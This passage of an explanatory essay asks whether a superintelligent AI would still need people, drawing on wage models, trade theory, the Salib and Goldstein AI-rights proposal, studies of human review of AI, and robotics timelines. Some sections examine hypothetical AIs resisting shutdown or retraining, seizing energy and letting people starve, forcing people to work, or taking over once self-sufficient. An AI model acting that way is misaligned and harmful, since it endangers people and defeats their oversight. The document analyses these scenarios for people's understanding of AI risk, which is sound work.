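Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and the exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which in this formula is a × Y / L. The wage therefore falls whenever labour grows faster than output.

If AI can do any job, adding AIs is like adding workers. Suppose, for illustration, that output equals technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1. If the labour supply grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, output grows about 63-fold and wages fall by about 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold and wages fall by only about half. Wages still fall because investment can't expand the supply of land, and technology would have to double to make up for the loss.

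Barnett thinks that technology might well keep wages up for many years, since AI would speed up research. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages couldn't stay below what a worker needed to live, because workers would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages up again. If AI filled that shortage, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

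He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and roughly 2 in 3 before 2125. These are his own guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that might protect human workers and for customers who might prefer to hire people.

Wages could also fall because people could no longer afford their tools. The engineer can write half a report an hour only if she has a computer and a desk. Suppose a building crew can do $500 of work a day with a crane and $50 without one, while a team of robots could do $5,000 with the same crane. The robots' operator can easily outbid the crew for the crane. Without it, the crew's output falls by 90 percent, although nobody on the crew has become less skilled. The simple example of comparative advantage leaves this out because it holds fixed what a person can do in an hour.

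A crew that owned the crane, however, could rent it to the robots and live well without working. Barnett's prediction is about wages, and people who own land, machines or shares have other income. Governments could also tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. Either way, people would survive on their property or political power rather than the value of their work.

Smith accepts that comparative advantage can fail when people and AIs need the same scarce resource. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they took up urban land and human effort that owners could use more profitably elsewhere. Similarly, AI could drive up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted his essay two years later, he wrote that readers could take it as an argument for some limit on data centres,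 so that AI never uses too much of the land and energy humans need.

### What Restrepo's model adds

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what might happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that his paper could be seen as a formal version of the argument for trading with ants. Restrepo assumes that a computer could do any human task with a finite amount of computing power, and that the world's supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical tasks, he counts the energy for the machines as part of that supply.

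He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and feeding people, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, which might include literature, hospitality and customer support, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest of the economy. He finds that computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

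Comparative advantage doesn't leave any of the bottlenecks to people alone. Suppose the AI makes only designs and people write all the reports, and every plant needs both. As computing power grows, designs pile up while the supply of reports stays the same, so the AI has to write reports as well. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with the textbook theory of comparative advantage, in which a large enough country makes both goods and its costs set the price.

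In the example, that price is ten designs per report. The engineer now gets the full five designs for her hour, and the AI's owner gains nothing by hiring her instead of letting the AI write the reports. She benefits from trade on these terms for as long as it continues. But any cost of briefing her or checking her work has to come out of her pay, because the owner makes no profit that could cover it.

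If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People have become an addition to the computers. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her at the hardest task she can do. Someone doing supplementary work that computers leave alone earns less than that, because otherwise it would pay to automate the job.

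Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all computers, so it falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the computers. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would reduce the human share to less than one part in 10^26.

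People could still earn a good income from a tiny share of an enormous economy. Restrepo shows that under his assumptions total wages would be higher than in a world without AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone with no AI and worked there as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy that makes the best use of its resources, their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them would raise total output.

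The argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or metals, it has to compete for them with an AI economy that can pay more. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and argues that wages and rents together would still rise. Workers who owned some land would benefit more from that than workers who owned none.

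His disagreement with Barnett is largely about A. If output can grow in proportion to computing power, A and wages both settle at a fixed level. If land or minerals run short, each new unit of computing power adds less than the last, so A and wages keep falling. Better technology raises A. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, and the formula for output implies that wages rise with knowledge even as labour's share of income goes to zero. Smith's hope for well-paid jobs therefore depends on how fast technology improves and whether anything besides computing power is scarce.

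In *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt the assumption that output would grow in step with labour and computing power, because scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could hold it back. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does. He compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, whereas the world would start from today's partly automated one. They add that the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to stop workers from receiving the value of what they produce. They also note that chip progress has slowed, so people could stay cheaper than machines at many tasks for a long time.

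The transition could be rough even if the outcome is good. In Restrepo's model, when a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers move gradually from one task to another and their pay changes smoothly. When automation is held back because nobody yet knows how to automate a task, people who can do that task may earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when someone works out how to automate it. Smith describes a similar result in a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, where wages drop abruptly, though not to zero, once machines take over the last task.

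### Taking instead of trading

In all of these models, each side owns what it has and can refuse a bad offer, but a superintelligence might be able to take what it wanted.

Grace replies that force is a poor substitute for most trade. Someone who conquers an ant colony gets some dirt and a few crumbs, but can't make the ants clean pipes. The same is true of people to some extent, because killing an engineer ends the engineer's work. But a conqueror doesn't have to kill anyone. People have forced others to work throughout history, and a being that could watch everyone at once might do it with fewer resources. Grace's reply therefore explains why an AI that needs human work would keep workers, but not necessarily why it would pay them.

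A stronger side could also replace its trading partner. One more machine like the AI in the example would write as many reports as 200 engineers. If the food, land and energy that keep 200 engineers alive were enough to build and run that machine, an AI that cared only about output would do better to build it. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it is about how to divide work among existing producers, not which producers are worth keeping.

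Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that whether people remain worth trading with depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, any computing it uses to steer repair robots leaves less for finding primes. People don't need chips to live, so it could hire them to look after its servers and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. Since there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than repairs. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it needs. It is also better at the repairs than they are, so it would save energy by doing the work itself, and it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

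Salib and Goldstein expect a more capable AI to face fewer shortages that put it in conflict with people. For example, it might invent a working fusion reactor, which would end its energy shortage and leave it short of chips again. That could happen, but the same ability would also help it build cheaper robots, which would make people less worth hiring. Trade would protect people in the long run only if the AI were good enough at engineering to end the energy shortage but not good enough to automate server repairs using few chips. No one knows how long the AI would stay between those two levels of ability.

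### Legal rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, don't assume that trade would start by itself. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. If people and a powerful AI promised to leave each other alone, neither could rely on the other's promise.

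They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and an AI, with invented payoffs. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If they keep the peace but don't trade, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. So both attack, and both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

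Salib and Goldstein propose to change the game by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as corporations already can. An AI could then sell a cancer cure for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. Each exchange in the game is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. No contract could enforce peace, because the victims of an attack might not survive to sue, but the prospect of future trade gives both sides a reason not to attack.

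The calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only mean that more rounds are necessary, but a large enough discount makes attacking the better choice however many rounds there are. If each round counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of exchanges adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per round. With one exchange a day, that allows a discount of about 20 percent a year. With one exchange a year, the AI would have to value next year's gains almost as much as this year's. An AI that expected to stop needing people would apply a similar discount, because it could not count on the later rounds.

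Even where both sides would gain more from trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best to strike first. Salib and Goldstein see the law as a way for people to signal that they intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence from human conflicts that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side expect to destroy the other with almost no losses and then do all of the other side's work itself.

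The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which people could not reliably control but which would still risk a lot in a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 percent on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. A weak AI would pose little danger with or without rights. An AI that could defeat humanity quickly, using few resources and without damaging anything it wanted, would have no such reason to compromise. If it also had nothing to gain from trade, Salib and Goldstein think humanity would die whether or not the AI had rights.

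They think an AI would need to be very powerful to reach that point, because people facing defeat could destroy resources out of spite, and because an AI with valuable work to do could still gain by leaving less valuable jobs to people. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might be that powerful. If so, the proposal would apply mainly to the weaker AIs that came before it.

Those weaker AIs might also use their earnings to grow stronger, until they no longer needed the bargain. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would let an AI keep its contracts and property only if it didn't use them to become more dangerous. An AI with wealth would at least have something to lose by breaking these rules, unlike one that already expects people to shut it down. But the threat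 of losing wealth only works if people can catch the AI and take its wealth away, so they would need to keep that power for as long as they relied on the rules.

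## The case that people catch errors machines miss

Someone who does a job worse than an AI might still improve the result by noticing the AI's mistakes. This would give a superintelligence a reason to keep people in the loop rather than just buy their reports in bulk, because it would need to hear about a mistake before the work goes ahead.

People could catch a machine's errors without being nearly as accurate as the machine, as long as they made different mistakes. Suppose an AI inspects 10,000 welds in a power plant and judges 99 percent of them correctly, while a human inspector judges only 70 percent correctly. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will correctly judge about 70 of the 100 welds that the AI gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then make about 30 mistakes instead of 100.

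The hard part is knowing whether to believe the inspector or the AI when they disagree. She will also disagree with the AI about 2,970 welds that it judged correctly, so she is right in only about one of every 43 disagreements.

Researchers distinguish *synergy*, where a human and an AI together do better than either alone, from *augmentation*, where they only need to do better than the human alone. If the AI's help raises the inspector's accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, but the AI would reach 99 percent alone, that is augmentation but not synergy. An AI that aimed only for accurate results would have no reason to include her without synergy.

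### Diverse problem solvers

The best-known mathematical argument for diversity is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random height between 0 and 100. A searcher is a simple program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the point each step would reach, moves there if that point is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher point. With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible searchers.

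In a team, each searcher starts where the last one stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher point. Over 50 trials, teams of ten random searchers reached an average height of 94.53, while teams of the ten best reached 92.56. The best searchers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also proved that, under three assumptions, a large enough random group of searchers will outperform an equally large group of the best searchers from a still larger random pool. The assumptions are that no searcher always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one searcher, and that one searcher is better on average than the rest.

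In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample uses solutions of equal value, so ruling out ties repairs the theorem. To show why the repaired version is trivial, she imagines six searchers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will include far more than fifty of the best searcher, so the best fifty from those throws are all copies of it. The theorem assumes that each searcher sometimes fails alone and that all of them together always succeed. Fifty copies of one searcher do no better than one, so it follows almost immediately that the random fifty beat the best fifty.

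Thompson thinks this makes the theorem useless for hiring people, because nobody can hire fifty copies of the same applicant. But an AI can copy itself, so the situation the theorem describes could arise with machines, even if the theorem may be trivial. Fifty identical AIs that search in the same way will miss the same things.

She also reran the simulation and found that the teams that were most diverse by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than typical random teams. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They confirmed the original result, in which random teams won, on 97.6 percent of 1,000 circles. They also found that teams chosen to cover as many step lengths as possible did even better than the random teams.

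However, they also found that the "best" searchers were only lucky, since success on one random circle didn't predict success on the next. When they made neighbouring points similar in height, good searchers stayed good from one circle to another, and teams of the best searchers won by a small margin. With a wider range of step lengths, random teams could win again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers a theorem with revised assumptions in which ability beats diversity.

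The model is a poor guide to a human working with a superintelligence, because its searchers are so evenly matched. In one typical run, the worst scored 84.3 alone and the best 87.3. Thompson also points out that a program could check all 2,000 points, and no team could improve on that. A superintelligence might be able to check every option in a small problem, but not in one too large for anyone to search completely.

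The model also assumes that every searcher can see how high each point is. The team moves only when the new point is higher, so a weak searcher at the end of the line can't do any harm. Unlike in the model, when the inspector objects to a weld, nobody can look up whether she is right.

### When overruling the machine helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out how often a person who overrides an AI must be right for the pair to achieve synergy, meaning higher accuracy than either has alone. In their framework, a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, and then someone settles on a final answer. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer follows the two of them whenever they agree. The pair then achieves synergy exactly when final answers that follow the person against the AI are right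 more often than wrong.

When a person reviews an AI's answers, the final answer can differ from the AI's only if the person overrides it. Each override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce, the pair is more accurate than the AI alone. It is also more accurate than the person alone, because the AI already was.

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical studies. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one.

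| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
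| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the last three studies, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the doctors improved with the AI's help, but the AI would have done better alone. In the knee study, 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI, and more than half of their overrides were wrong. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists watched video clips with a real AI tool, and almost four in five of their overrides were right. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only seven doctors and a dozen images.

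In all three successes, the doctors were already more accurate than the AI. The condition allows a less accurate person to improve a more accurate machine, but none of the seven studies contains an example.

In Campagner and colleagues' counts for the four failures, doctors who were right at first when the AI was wrong kept the right answer at least 84 percent of the time. But doctors often kept their wrong answers too. The radiologists did so in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. These counts suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI can discourage doctors from correcting it.

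The counts also show that people need to judge well when to defer to an AI, even if the two make different mistakes. The radiologists and their AI were both wrong at first in 83 of 1,548 cases, close to the 73 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In the colorectal study, both were wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 cases, about twice the expected number. Combining their judgments therefore had more potential to help in the radiology study, but the endoscopists were much better at deciding when to defer to the AI.

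### The arithmetic as the machine improves

A better AI makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch and gives more correct answers for a person to overturn. If the AI's accuracy is a, the person corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers, then

change in accuracy = c × (1 − a) − w × a

A person who catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct answers helps only while the AI is less than about 91 percent accurate. If the AI is 80 percent accurate, she corrects 10 answers in every 100 and spoils 4, a gain of 6 points. If it is 99 percent accurate, she corrects half an answer in every 100 and spoils almost 5, a loss of about 4.5 points. To help at 99 percent, she would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.5 percent of its correct answers.

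These invented rates aren't far from real ones. The endoscopists in the colorectal study reached the right answer in 42 percent of the cases the AI got wrong, and the wrong answer in 5.5 percent of the cases it got right. That raised accuracy about 7 points above the AI's own 73 percent. At the same rates, they would lower accuracy by about 5 points if the AI were 99 percent accurate. Their rates would probably change, because doctors who knew that an AI was almost always right would overrule it less often. But they might then catch fewer of its errors too.

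Counting every mistake equally may undervalue the person. At 99 percent accuracy, she spoils about ten correct answers for each error she catches. But if spoiling an answer means replacing a sound weld, and catching an error prevents an explosion, she could be well worth having.

The person also needn't check everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) models a person who sees how confident the AI is in each answer and follows it only when it is more likely to be right than they are. An AI could apply the same rule itself and ask for help only when in doubt. Suppose the person is right 70 percent of the time, whatever the question, and there is a 92 percent chance that the AI is more confident in a given right answer than in a given wrong one. By the paper's formula, the person would raise an AI's accuracy from 80 percent to about 88 percent by deciding roughly a quarter of the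 questions. If the AI were already 99 percent accurate, the person would decide only about 4 questions in 1,000 and raise its accuracy to 99.07 percent.

A person can still help a very accurate AI a little, if the AI refers cases to them when its confidence is low. But this doesn't catch mistakes that the AI makes with full confidence. Those need a separate check, which another AI could do if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

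### Mistakes that AI models share

Present-day AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for guessing.

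Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and design. If that trend continued, better AIs would be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

Random guessing is a generous standard of comparison, though, because people may also fall for tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) roughly compares models with human forecasters. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper cites earlier research that puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from different questions, but the gap is large.

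Shared errors make voting much less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, so, as with the welds, the right answer was usually available but hard to pick out.

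Mixing models can still help when there is a good way to choose among their answers. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a mixed team did far better than a uniform one when a judge chose the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. Adding a much weaker model to a strong mixed team was associated with a higher win rate, as the diversity argument predicts, although no human was involved. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports a score of 0.349 across nine optimisation tasks for a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, compared with 0.215 for three copies of GPT-4o and 0.250 for three copies of Gemini. Some of that gain may come simply from including Claude, which was by far the best of the three at packing circles.

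These studies show that today's AIs resemble each other, but they don't show that people would catch errors that the AIs all miss. People's mistakes may also overlap with the machines', as they did in the colorectal study.

### Minds built to differ

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the diversity argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that even if a superintelligence benefited from varied advice, people wouldn't be the best source of it, because the superintelligence could design AI minds far more diverse than humans.

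The similarity of current models is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because it mostly reflects how companies happen to build them. Human brains also share a basic design, so a designer with more freedom could presumably produce greater variety. Grim and colleagues found that deliberately varied teams beat random ones, which supports the argument. A superintelligence that knew the available methods could choose minds to cover them, whereas humanity's mix of methods is partly accidental.

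But a superintelligence could build minds using only the methods it knew about. Suppose it wrongly believes that a certain alloy never cracks. It could build a thousand minds with different approaches to designing power plants and still give them all the same false data about the alloy. It could reduce this risk by having some of them learn from raw measurements, or by varying their design at random. Random variation doesn't require it to know where its mistake is, although many of the resulting minds would be worse than the original.

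The superintelligence would then have to recognise good advice. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the scores were too low for models more accurate than the grader, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grader was mistaken. A superintelligence that graded its advisers by its own opinions would likewise dismiss the one that warned it about the alloy.

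The AI would dismiss a human engineer's warning for the same reason, so this difficulty isn't a reason to prefer people to machines. Her warning would help only if she could overrule the AI or persuade it with evidence, such as a cracked sample. An AI that accepted the sample from her could also accept it from another machine.

A superintelligence could check whether its advisers shared its blind spots by giving them problems with known answers and counting how often they failed together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a small version of such a test. Each model answers difficult science questions five times, and the analysis measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. It compares this with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same questions, which helps distinguish a similarity between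 two models from a wrong answer that models in general tend to give. According to the title, inferred differences in how the models produce their answers predict which ones will fail together.

Such tests work best where answers are available. They could miss a flaw that shows up only in a kind of accident that has never happened. The superintelligence couldn't be sure that its advisers would notice that flaw, and it would have no test to show that people would either.

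Even if the AI could build varied minds and test them thoroughly, people would still offer some insurance against mistakes inherited from its designs, because evolution and experience shaped human minds before the AI existed. That might be worth something, but probably not much. In the earlier example, the engineer's review of the power plant was worth $5 million on average, enough to justify a five-day delay. If the other AIs found nine in ten of the flaws she would have found, her review would be worth only $500,000, enough to justify half a day's delay.

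A superintelligence also wouldn't need many people to catch its errors. In Hong and Page's simulation, doubling a team of randomly chosen searchers from ten to twenty raised its score only from 94.53 to 94.72. A superintelligence might therefore keep a small panel of human advisers, or build imitations of them, and not need anyone else's judgement.

This argument assumes that the AI and its human advisers agree on what counts as an error. No outside test could replace people's authority on what they want, but an AI with goals of its own might not care what they want. If the engineer objected that the AI's power plant would poison the town's water, she could be right about the water, and the AI could still not count the poisoning as a mistake.

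## The case that machines would still need human hands

An AI that had no use for people's judgement could still need their hands. Even with a perfect design for a power plant, someone has to pour the foundations, install the turbine and later replace worn bearings. People do most of that work today, and they also run the grid that powers the AI's chips. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI that emerged in a society like ours.

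This argument needs fewer assumptions than the ones about trade and errors. The AI only has to want something that requires it to keep running. It doesn't have to respect contracts, make mistakes that people would notice, or care about anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about a superintelligence that can build whatever it needs, so the dispute is over how long an AI would take to reach that point.

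### What self-sufficiency would take

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers AIs self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead.

To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to run the power stations, mend the power lines and maintain the buildings that house the chips. To grow, they would also need new buildings, new power stations and more chips. Making chips involves digging very pure quartz out of specialised mines, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines. Ships and lorries would have to carry material between all these places, and the ships, lorries and robots would also need to be built and repaired.

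A single job that robots couldn't do could eventually stop all the others. If robots could do everything except replace the lenses in a lithography machine, chip-making would stop once the lenses wore out.

Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

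Ability alone wouldn't make AI self-sufficient. If robots could run power stations but people still did the work, an AI that suddenly lost those people might not build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

### Automated laboratories

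Laboratory work suits automation because it happens indoors, in small volumes, at machines that robots can reach. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them in tiny wells and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six months the system tested nearly 30,000 recipes. The best cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

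People still did a lot of the work. They prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe could vary by more than 40 percent. GPT-5 noted this, but people fixed it by testing the liquids by hand and changing some of the solutions, which cut the typical variation to 17 percent. Halfway through, people also improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. Results improved sharply after these changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's own ideas.

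The robots tested each recipe several times, on plates that also held known amounts of the protein for comparison. People then made the most promising recipes by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher, and the $422 figure comes from these tests. The $698 figure comes from another team's published results, so differences between the laboratories could account for some of the gap. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, they detected only nine. They also found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates. On one of these, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars.

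OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden also generated 1,933 hypotheses of its own about yeast, and the researchers chose five amino acids to test. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian report on the same work, says robots tested each condition on ten separate cultures. The system had predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of very sugary conditions, but lysine protected the cells. In some tests with formic acid, a control substance had at least as strong an effect as the amino acid, so the researchers didn't count those results as support.

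People at Chalmers were contributors when they mixed the stock solutions and carried some of the plates between machines, and approvers when they checked the plans for safety. People at Google's automated laboratory similarly review the AI's molecules and plans and watch over the robots. The science reporter 张 (2026) describes in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* how the AI there briefly seemed to have found a better molecule, until a control showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target.

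By November 2026, at least one laboratory had left people even less to do. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designs and runs DNA experiments from a single typed request. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists the two remaining chores as restocking the chemicals and servicing the machines. AutoDNA stored a file in DNA and recovered it exactly, and it identified a known cancer mutation. People already knew the right answers, so these experiments tested accuracy well but were a weaker test of how AutoDNA would handle something unexpected.

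King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades AI scientists from level 0, an ordinary computational tool, to level 5, which would find important problems and invent new methods by itself. At level 3, a system runs whole cycles of experiments, but people set the goal and decide what it may do. GPT-5's protein experiments fit level 3. King thinks no current system matches a first-rate human scientist.

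Better robots could take over much of the remaining loading, carrying and repairing. But the automation covers only work inside the laboratory. Ginkgo had an outside company produce its DNA in bulk, and its robots used plates, chemicals and electricity that people elsewhere made and delivered.

### Workers with earpieces

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them. The explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They divide it into three stages: human labour under AI direction, fully automated factories, and machines that build things at a very small scale.

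They expect AI-directed human labor to come first because it wouldn't require better robots. Workers would carry cameras and microphones so the AI could watch what they did and tell them the next step. The engineer who once reviewed the power plant's plans might now tighten bolts, following the AI's instructions through an earpiece.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could multiply physical output by about ten. They assume that ordinary workers could become about twice as productive, close to the best workers today, and that better organisation could triple the output of ordinary firms. They then double the result to account for office workers moving into manual jobs, which gives twelve, and round down to ten. The doubling for office workers looks generous, because twice as many builders can't do twice as much with the same number of cranes.

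Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might then be enough, with robots doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs left for people are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

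### How long people would be needed

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about robots. Cotra says that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she suspects that their software limits their usefulness more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Six years ago he wrote that a simple delivery robot seemed about to spread everywhere, but it still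 hasn't, even though it worked well.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that skilled control can make up for crude hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. This is good evidence about dexterity, but it isn't evidence against Lee's point about repair, because people maintained the hooks and the arms.

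Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI could do every physical job. They start from the fact that American manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and equipment are worth. If manufacturers put all of that value into more buildings and equipment, they would double their capacity in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would cut this to about a year.

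They also imagine a $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 each. It would pay for itself in five months, though the cost of building new factories would make a real doubling slower. They call their work a rough research note, and its conclusions range from about a year to "a few years".

Binder reaches a similar figure with a more detailed method. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other to calculate how fast output could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Growth would be slower at first because so few robots exist. Even with a rush of investment, electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

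*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the robot population might double in months, and eventually as fast as fruit flies do. It also mentions duckweed, which can double in under 48 hours. These organisms show that physical things can copy themselves very quickly, but robots would need to build chip factories as well as more robots.

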